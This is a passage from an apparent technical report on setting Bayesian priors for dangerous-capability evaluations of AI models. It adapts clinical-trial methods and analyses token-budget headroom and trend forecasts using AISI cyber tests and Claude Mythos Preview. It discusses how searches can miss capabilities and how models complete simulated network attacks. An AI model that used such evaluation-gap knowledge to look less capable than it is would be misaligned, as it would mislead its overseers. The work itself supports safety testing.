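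The power prior works the same way for capability counts. In the earlier invented example, people found 24 late capabilities in four old models. If each model counts as one complete campaign, the power prior is Gamma(24δ, 4δ). Setting δ to 1, 1/4 and 1/40 gives Gamma(24, 4), Gamma(6, 1) and Gamma(0.6, 0.1), the three priors with a mean of six in the first table of this report. The partial-pooling estimate for the same four models, Gamma(3.4, 0.56), corresponds to a δ of 0.14.

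The mean stays at six whatever δ is. Because δ is fixed in advance, the power prior keeps its initial weight even if the new results contradict the old ones.

### Robust mixture priors

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, dealt with this problem by mixing the historical prior with a vague one:

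p(θ) = (1 − w) × p_hist(θ) + w × p_vague(θ).

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the prior probability that the old trials are irrelevant to the new one. Bayes' rule updates that probability along with everything else. Write m_hist and m_vague for the probability of the new data under each part of the mixture. The weight on the vague part then becomes

w′ = w · m_vague / [w · m_vague + (1 − w) · m_hist].

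For r responders among n patients, a Beta(a, b) prior gives

m = C(n, r) × B(a + r, b + n − r) / B(a, b),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r patients from n and B is the beta function. A flat prior makes every value of r equally likely, so m_vague is 1/(n + 1).

The table applies these formulas to a mixture of the trial's Beta(11, 32) prior and a flat prior. The flat prior starts with a weight of 20%, as in Weber and colleagues' example. Only the first row is a real result.

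| Placebo responders | New weight on the flat part | Estimated rate, historical prior alone | Estimated rate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 10% | 24% | 25% |
| 3 of 6 | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 6 of 6 | 98% | 35% | 87% |
| 12 of 24 | 39% | 34% | 40% |
| 30 of 60 | 63% | 40% | 46% |
| 50 of 100 | 74% | 43% | 48% |

If all six placebo patients respond, the mixture gives almost no weight to the historical data, and the drug no longer looks better. But if three of six respond, twice the rate the old trials suggest, the weight on the flat part hardly changes, because six patients can easily produce three responders by chance. The historical prior gives that result a probability of 0.139 and the flat prior gives it 0.143, so the result is almost no evidence about which part of the mixture is right. At the same response rate, it takes about 40 patients before the flat part has more than half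 of the weight.

Weber and colleagues calculated how often the trial would wrongly declare success, using their rebuilt prior and groups of 24 and 6. When the true response rate is 25% in both groups, this error rate is about 2% with or without the vague part. When the true rate is 50% in both, including the vague part lowers the error rate from 32% to 19%, so a moderate conflict still produces many errors. Including it also lowers the chance of detecting a drug that works as well as the designers assumed, from 87% to 77%.

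A note on Novartis' *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* describes prior-data conflict as a matter of degree rather than something one can clearly diagnose. That description is fair for small trials, and it applies even more to a search that finds two dangerous capabilities or none.

### When the test finds nothing

In a drug trial, a conflict between old and new data is usually a reason to trust the new data, because doctors can see whether a patient has responded. When testers search a model for capabilities, an unexpectedly low count may instead mean that they searched poorly.

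Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators give 80% weight to Gamma(6, 1), based on earlier models, and 20% to the vague prior Gamma(0.6, 0.1). They test until bt = 1, by their own estimate of the detection rate, and find nothing. The probability of finding nothing is (β/(β + q))^α, with q = 0.63 as before, which is 5% under the historical prior and 30% under the vague one. The weight on the vague prior therefore rises from 20% to 59%. The expected number of capabilities still undiscovered is 0.7 under the mixture, compared with 1.4 under the historical prior alone. If the rule is to stop when fewer than one capability is expected to remain, the evaluators can stop under the "robust" mixture but not under the historical prior alone.

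Suppose they keep the Gamma(6, 1) prior throughout and put the 20% doubt on the detection rate instead. With probability 0.2, their methods suit this model badly and bt is only 0.1, which would give them a 58% chance of finding nothing. If they do find nothing, the probability that their methods suit the model badly rises from 20% to 73%, and the expected number of capabilities still undiscovered is 4.0.

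| Where the evaluators put a 20% doubt | Expected number undiscovered after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.4 |
| Whether earlier models are relevant | 0.7 |
| Whether the search works on this model | 4.0 |

The same failed search halves the estimate in one case and nearly triples it in the other. Evaluators who copy the robust prior from drug trials without also doubting the detection rate will tend to discard cautionary evidence from earlier models just when a failed search would be most misleading. They can't tell from the search result which doubt is right, which is another reason to measure the detection rate separately.

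### What the US regulator asks for

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) draft expectations for trials that rely on Bayesian methods for their main conclusion. The FDA published the draft in January 2026, and as of 19 February its web page for the document carried the labels "Not for implementation" and "Contains non-binding recommendations". The comment period ran until 13 March, according to BioPharm International (2026).

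In the guidance, the FDA asks companies to specify any prior in advance and to give a "strong justification" for one that borrows outside information. The justification has to cover whether the trial would be feasible without borrowing and how relevant the old data are. Relevance depends partly on whether the patients, endpoints and measurements match, how recent the data are, and whether standard care has changed since. Companies should also describe each source they used, list and explain any they excluded, and include "evidence that may suggest skepticism". The FDA suggests that it can help to choose how to borrow before anyone on the team has seen the results to be borrowed.

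The guidance also gives an easy test for exchangeability. Seeing the outcomes without their labels should not help anyone guess the labels. The overall benchmark scores of successive AI models clearly fail this test.

The FDA asks companies to measure the prior's weight by its effective sample size, reported across the whole plausible range of outcomes along with summaries such as the mean and maximum. Companies should simulate the trial under various degrees of conflict between the prior and the new data, including the case where the drug has no effect, and plan to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. After the trial, they should report how much the data conflicted with the prior and what the conclusion would have been with more or less borrowing from earlier data.

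In a trial in children, adult results used at full weight would often meet the criterion for success before any child had taken the drug, and could overwhelm whatever the trial found. The FDA therefore recommends a prior centred on a benefit similar to the one in adults, but with more uncertainty. Discounting the earlier data doesn't by itself show that the prior is weak enough. The secukinumab trial discounted its old data heavily, and the results from its placebo group still couldn't change the verdict.

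Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, writes that the central message is that companies have to justify their designs explicitly, "not merely that 'Bayes is allowed'". RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the drug makers' association PhRMA welcomed the draft but wanted the FDA to balance its demands for justification and documentation against the need for flexibility.

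### Comparisons with earlier AI models

AI developers also borrow evidence from earlier models, though usually without writing down a prior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, uses the term "relative capability assessments" for inferring a new model's risk by comparing it with earlier models. If the new model does no better on the relevant tests than an earlier one that proved acceptably safe, the developer concludes that the new one is acceptable too.

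This argument needs good evidence about the old model's risk, and the developer has to elicit both models' capabilities equally well. A benchmark result obtained last year with last year's scaffold is a poor comparison for a model tested today. Reusing old prompts on the new model can be just as misleading, because people may have spent months adapting them to its predecessor. Comparing each model only with the one before also allows small increases to accumulate. If a developer accepts a 3% increase each time, the score is 34% higher after ten generations.

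The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, formally allows signatories to use this kind of comparison to reduce their obligations. A developer that treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk can, for example, skip independent external evaluation of that risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and what it can do.

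The comparison has three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. There must also be no known difference between the models, such as in architecture or safeguards, that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

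These conditions resemble the FDA's questions about relevance, but they don't specify how much weight the old assessment should carry. A developer who passes the comparison applies the old conclusion at close to full weight, which in drug-trial terms means a δ near 1. The code partly makes up for this by limiting the comparison to models that seem no more capable than the reference model.

Benchmarks measure demonstrated capability, however, and two models with the same scores can have different amounts of undiscovered capability. In the first example in this report, evaluators found two capabilities and expected 1.8 more. If a new model matched the old one on every test and the two were exchangeable, the same 1.8 would apply to the new model. But if the new model responds better to tools or longer runs that the lightweight benchmarks don't use, its expected remainder is higher, and the scores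 don't reflect this. A developer could check by giving both models a short period of the strongest elicitation available and comparing how much each one improves.

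## Larger token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, directly measured headroom for one kind of elicitation, giving models more tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and a token budget limits how many tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. AISI tested older and newer models at budgets far above the usual ones, so its results show how well a predecessor's headroom predicts its successor's.

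### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

Evaluators limit token budgets to keep tests affordable. Until recently, the limit made little difference to results, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes in longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this appears to have changed for frontier models since November 2025.

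AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested models from before and during that month on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier parts of a run, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. Larger budgets raised success rates for old and new models, and the new ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that no model could solve them.

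AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Goel and Okumoto's formula would underestimate these late gains, just as it underestimates how many hard-to-find faults remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 25% of attempts within 5 million tokens and 30% within 10 million. The formula fits both rates exactly with a ceiling of 31%. But if every further doubling adds another 5 percentage points, the success rate reaches 42% at 50 million tokens.

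AISI cautions that it had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to about $3,550. Evaluators therefore have little reason to rely on a prior about headroom for tasks of this size, since they can afford to measure it.

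### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside cybersecurity. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks in a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
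- HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields

The study also uses AISI's earlier results on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text by defeating a system's security, and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It covers 12 models in total, but only two were tested on all seven benchmarks.

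On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model received feedback after every submission on whether its answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. It could submit up to 999 times, and on most of the benchmarks an attempt succeeded if any submission was correct. The score without feedback therefore shows whether a model ever produced a correct answer, even if it would not have chosen that answer itself. This measure suits offensive hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works, better than it suits medical advice.

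McFadyen and colleagues plotted success against tokens by recording when each attempt first reached its best score. The curve's height at any budget is the average score the attempts had reached by then. One long run therefore also gives results for every smaller budget, as long as the model would have worked the same way with fewer tokens. Headroom between two budgets is the difference in the curve's height.

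The table gives the average gain between the budgets that published evaluations typically use and the largest budgets in the study.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.0 |
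| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The figures combine runs with and without feedback. For Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the study used only 12 of its problems and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting budget. Published evaluations of TerminalBench limit time instead of tokens, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens. An evaluator who uses a headroom figure to set a prior therefore needs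 to know both the starting budget and the larger one.

### When a curve goes flat

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether each curve was still rising at the largest budget by measuring its growth over the last doubling:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Here y is the success rate in percentage points, cap is the largest budget, and g is the growth per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a curve as flat if g was below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

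By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. All six had levelled off on HealthBench. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, probably because the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could get no further and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the attack.

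A few runs can change the test's result. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success is worth 0.2 points, and the curve counts as flat with one success in the last doubling of the budget but as rising with two. If the true growth were 2 points per tenfold increase, evaluators would expect three of these late successes but would get one or none about 20% of the time. FrontierMath had only 60 attempts per model in each condition, so even with true growth of 5 points per tenfold increase, the last doubling would produce no successes about 40% of the time. These calculations assume that late successes are independent, and the test is less reliable if they cluster on a few tasks.

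The test setup can also flatten a curve. In this study, a second AI model ended an attempt if it judged that at least three submissions in a row had the same meaning. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%. Only 8% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts used all 30 million tokens. The gain between 16 and 30 million was small partly because most attempts had stopped before using the extra tokens. A model that was repeating itself probably wouldn't have made much use of them under the same instructions, but it might have with a different scaffold.

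*Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows how much the method can matter. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks, using several methods with matched token budgets. With independent attempts, the model solved 80% of the tasks at 1,000 tokens, 78% at 5,000 and still well below 100% at 20,000. With a loop that let it revise its work using feedback, it solved 58% at 1,000 tokens, 93% at 5,000 and at least 98% at 20,000. An evaluator who chose a method based on the 1,000-token results would have picked independent attempts, which leveled off at larger budgets.

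A low token cap can completely hide how much a model would gain from a larger budget. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the evaluators set a low cap for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The model hardly seemed to gain from larger budgets, but the cap left the evaluators with almost no results from larger budgets to compare.

### Long runs and fresh starts

An evaluator can also divide a fixed token budget among several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long. At the largest budgets, ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where longer runs had barely helped. The gain was 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and about 3 on each of the other two benchmarks.

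Grading errors may explain part of the HealthBench gain. The AI model that graded the answers made large errors in both directions, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that these cancel out on average. They don't cancel when the score comes from the best of ten attempts, because that favours answers the grader overrated. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because a check against two stronger graders found only one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones.

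METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw a similar difference in RE-Bench, its set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. Its researchers expected scores to level off quickly because models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed so error-prone. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, recounts that scores instead kept rising as the researchers collected more attempts. Scores from single attempts typically levelled off, but RE-Bench tasks usually let the model see its score as it works, so a simple scaffold could run many short attempts and keep the best result.

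Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured the point at which a fresh start becomes the better choice. They gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems and rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. On this scale, independent attempts have a known rate of return. If one group makes n attempts and another makes m, the best attempt overall comes from the first group with probability n/(n + m). The odds are n to m, which corresponds to a lead of

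400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Elo points. Ten times as many attempts therefore always gain 400 points.

Several agents at first improved faster than they would have with fresh starts, but in the combined results all four improved more slowly than that at the largest budgets, though they were still improving. On one packing puzzle, the change came at 38 million tokens for Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Liu and colleagues then divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. The result beat a single long session by 264 points, which means a better solution in about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

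Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then has trouble abandoning it. Better solutions were still possible, because in programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, the best human contestants kept improving and on one problem overtook agents that had levelled off. A flat curve from one long run is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent. In terms of the Goel-Okumoto formula, the detection rate b falls as a run goes on, and a restart can raise it again.

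### How headroom changed between generations

AISI's July findings compare generations of models by their 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on cyber tasks, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Small budgets lower the estimate because long tasks tend to need more tokens. One long task, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

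Among models from the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster across releases at the larger budget than at the smaller one. In *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. The end points of those ranges imply a difference closer to 70 or 80%, so the 60% figure is approximate.

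If the horizon grows faster at the larger budget, the factor between the two budgets must also grow. Take a doubling time of 79 days at the smaller budget, the middle of the range, and a trend that is 60% steeper at the larger one. Over four months, the factor grows by

2^(0.6 × 120/79) ≈ 1.9.

A frontier model released four months before the latest one would then have gained a factor of 7/1.9, or about 3.7, from the larger budget. An evaluator who measured a 2-hour horizon for the new model at 2.5 million tokens and applied the earlier model's factor would predict about 7 hours at 50 million tokens, but the actual figure was 14 hours.

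This calculation depends on the fitted trends, and the only individual model for which AISI gives numbers fits them less well. Its horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. That is a much smaller gain in hours than the frontier's rise from 2 to 14 hours, but nearly the same proportional increase. The estimates of the longest horizons also rest on few tasks. AISI had only six tasks that took eight hours or more when it reported its earlier cyber trend. It used the cap of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

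As a second check, McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's release date with the slope of its success curve after it starts to solve tasks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve and about 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for the other two. With six models, a correlation of at least 0.60 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is therefore strong for cyber tasks and only suggestive for mathematics and command-line work.

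The pattern reverses for independent attempts. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less when the budget was split across ten attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse than with one long attempt. An estimate based on a predecessor's headroom can therefore be too low for long runs and too high for repeated short ones.

Performance on individual tasks is less predictable than average performance. AISI reports in a footnote that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. It describes the work as forthcoming and doesn't explain how it counted. Some of these declines could be due to chance. If two models have a 50% success rate on a task and each make five attempts, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a new model will succeed at every task its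 predecessor did, though the predecessor's success is a good reason to expect it.

### Using the results in a prior

The variation between models limits how precisely their results can set a prior for a new one. With feedback, the six models gained an average of 11.9 points on FrontierMath, with a standard deviation of 10.1. If a seventh model were exchangeable with them, a rough 95% range for its gain would be 0 to 40 points. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives 0 to 1.1 points. A prior that averaged the two benchmarks would be far too high for SWE-Bench Pro and too low for FrontierMath.

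Differences can be large even within one field. *Beyond Success Rate* found that agents solved more Cybench hacking tasks when they could spend more, while on a benchmark for defensive security the runs that spent more did not necessarily score higher. Evaluators therefore need a separate estimate of headroom for each domain, and for cyber tasks they need a trend as well. The equation from the Firefox section can supply both:

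log m_k = μ + γx_k + ε_k.

Here m_k is the factor by which model k's horizon rises between two stated budgets, and x_k is now its release date. Each domain has its own μ and γ. AISI's results support a positive γ for cyber tasks. In medicine or general knowledge, a prior for γ centred on zero would be more reasonable. γ can't stay positive indefinitely, because a model that succeeds at nearly everything with a small budget has little left to gain on the same tasks.

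Studies since July cover newer models but give weaker evidence about cause and effect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents scored higher when they used more of their computing budget. The correlation was 0.55 over 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself, but the study cautions that an agent may simply continue when its search is going well. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests agents on chip layout, found that OpenAI's models put more effort into larger circuits and lost less of their score on them. Most of the open-weight models already put a lot of effort into small circuits, which left less room to increase it on large ones. The study concludes that most of the agents could still benefit from more computation.

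A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's capabilities. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Once a model has solved a test, a larger token budget can show that it succeeds more often or faster, but not how much harder a task it could do.

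Evaluators most need a prior for tasks that would take a person weeks, which AISI estimates can require billions of tokens. In the March study, 50 million tokens cost up to $60. At that rate, a single attempt with a billion tokens would cost $1,200, and evaluators would need several attempts at each of many tasks. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs. Evaluators can check these methods the same way they would check a prior, by hiding an older model's results above 10 million tokens and forecasting its success rate at 50 million. Evaluators should repeat the check on several generations of models to see whether the forecasts fall further short each time, because newer models may gain more from the same increase in tokens.

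## Claude Mythos Preview and the forecasts made from trends

A trend fitted to earlier models gives evaluators a prior for a new model before they test it. Claude Mythos Preview is useful for checking such priors. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. AISI tested its cyber capabilities that month and had estimated the trend in those capabilities twice in the previous five months, so anyone can compare the results with what the trend implied.

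### What the trends implied

AISI's trend follows the 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Over the five months from November to April, that gives

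2^(5/8) ≈ 1.5 at the first rate, and 2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1 at the second.

Other estimates differ by about as much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months for cyber tasks since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024.

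| Trend | Doubling time, in months | Growth over five months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| AISI in November 2025, cyber tasks | 8 | 1.5 |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| AISI in February 2026, cyber tasks | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

AISI didn't offer its estimates as forecasts. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes 8 months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so it already allowed for faster growth.

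AISI also checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which correspond to growth by a factor of 2.3 and 2.0 over five months. This narrow range is little evidence that the next model will follow the trend, because the check only tests how much the fitted line depends on existing models. The estimate had just fallen from 8 months to 4.7.

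### What AISI measured

AISI gives the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, as 16 minutes. If that model was on the trend, a frontier model in early April should have had a horizon of about 28 minutes at the slower rate or 40 minutes at the faster one. Within the same token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that would take an expert more than 8 hours, and did so on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI concluded that both models had substantially exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether they had started a new one.

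A horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so it can be much shorter than the longest task a model completes. AISI's text gives no single horizon for either model. In July, AISI reported a horizon of 2 hours for the best models at this token limit. That is three times the 40 minutes that the faster rate implied for April, though it may describe a later model.

The error bars on the new horizons extend very high. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI couldn't measure how quickly the models' success rate falls on longer tasks. The six long tasks don't set a firm lower limit either. A model that could complete only 80% of such tasks would still complete all six about 26% of the time.

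### Why another analysis found almost no jump

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, fitted a trend to each of several cyber benchmarks and pooled the results, which put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend. A month later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used much the same kind of evidence and put the model about seven months ahead. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index.

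| Measure | Mythos Preview, months ahead of trend | GPT-5.5, months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |
| Pooled cyber benchmarks, *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) |

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different versions of the model. Some early results came from an internal checkpoint, a snapshot taken before training had finished. Epoch AI found this version close to GPT-5.5 and the April version much stronger. AISI also saw a difference between versions. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the simulated network attack The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3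 of 10. The gap on The Last Ones could be luck, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 13% of the time. The first successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

The choice of benchmarks also mattered. In *How good is Mythos?*, the strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning models are near the highest score its flawed tasks allow. A saturated test hides differences between strong models, and Epoch could use harder tests of exploit development that came out later. Epoch's estimate is therefore the better guide to exploit development, though its interval of 3 to 13 months leaves the size of the jump very uncertain.

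The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations and found 262% more in May than in the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so people were searching much harder and would have found more even at the same detection rate.

The way evaluators score an attack can also create an apparent jump. Before April, no model had completed The Last Ones, so a trend in completed attacks would have predicted that the next model would fail too. Progress through its 32 steps looked smoother. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and completed 28 in its best attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22. A prior based on steps would have made the first completed attack much less surprising.

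### The same models on a general index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability. On this index, the April models were close to trend. *How good is Mythos?* estimated a score of 160.35 for Mythos Preview, which is about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.7, about a month behind the trend line, which was at 160.1 on the model's release date. On the cyber index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, so a prior based on the general trend would have been roughly right about its general capability but too low for its hacking.

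Anthropic's own version of the index put Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead, but it compared the model only with earlier Anthropic models. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic made more than half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether this is the start of a faster trend. Some of that progress was probably catching up. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 4.3 and 2.2 points below the industry-wide line, which rises 14 points a year. A forecaster who fits a trend only to Anthropic's models will mistake a return to the frontier for a sudden acceleration.

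The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests another explanation in *Claude Mythos #3*. He argues that the model does not break the trend after accounting for its size and the time that had passed, but that developers' renewed ability to increase size is effectively a break. If he is right, a forecaster who knew about the larger model could have raised the prior before any tests, but outside evaluators often lack that information.

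### How a fitted line becomes a prior

A trend line gives only a central estimate. To turn it into a prior, evaluators have to add three kinds of uncertainty:

log₂ h = α + βt + ε + J.

Here h is the new model's horizon and t is its release date. The intercept α and slope β are uncertain because they are fitted to a small number of models. The term ε is the new model's distance from the line, and J is zero unless the trend breaks.

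Epoch's method covers the first two kinds. It produces 500 versions of its index by resampling the data and fits a line to each version. If E is the new model's score, the forecast distribution is

F(E | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν[(E − a_d − b_d·t)/s_d],

where the sum runs over the 500 fits. Fit d has intercept a_d, slope b_d and typical scatter s_d, and F_ν is the Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has thicker tails. For 23 April 2026 this gives a 90% range of 157.2 to 164.8, or about six months of progress from end to end. By 31 December the range is about a third wider.

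GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April and scored 161.7, well within the range, but Epoch had used that score to fit the line. A simple refit to the eleven earlier record-setting models predicts 159.4, with a 90% range of about 157.1 to 161.7, which puts the score at the upper end. This range is somewhat too narrow because the refit ignores measurement error in the scores. The general index did contain a mild surprise in April, which the published line understates.

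Neither calculation includes J, the chance of a break. Epoch found that the frontier rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and 14 points a year afterwards. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the older line to 23 April 2026 gives about 143, roughly 19 points too low. The break would not have shown in the score of o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series, which was still within the older line's 90% range. OpenAI's o1 exceeded that range three months later.

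Even the date of the break is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the release of o1-mini, and finds a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

Epoch's data contain one break in trend in the 39 months from GPT-4 to the latest record. If breaks happen at a constant rate, the chance of another in any five months is about 12%. One event is poor evidence for a rate, so the 95% range for that chance is wide, from 0.3% to 51%. Evaluators have to choose a figure largely by judgement and report how much their conclusion depends on it.

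An example shows why the figure matters. It uses the 8-month doubling time and the 12% chance of a break from above, but the other inputs are invented. Five months of growth adds 0.625 doublings. Suppose that the standard deviation is 0.2 doublings for uncertainty in the line and 0.4 for scatter, which combine to √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45. The probability that the horizon rises at least fourfold, or two doublings, is then about 0.1%. Now suppose that a break would add a term J with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. Including the 12% chance of a break raises the probability to 2.4%, more than twenty times as high, while the central forecast stays the same. If the horizon does rise exactly fourfold, the probability that the trend has broken goes from 12% to about 75%.

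### Estimating the best score for a given training compute

Forecasters can also use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of its release date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well models with a given amount of initial training can perform after post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with published weights, and tested about 2,400 more models. The study covers six benchmarks and models from 2022 to 2026.

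For each level of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98% of models fall below. They call this the capability boundary and describe it with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))).

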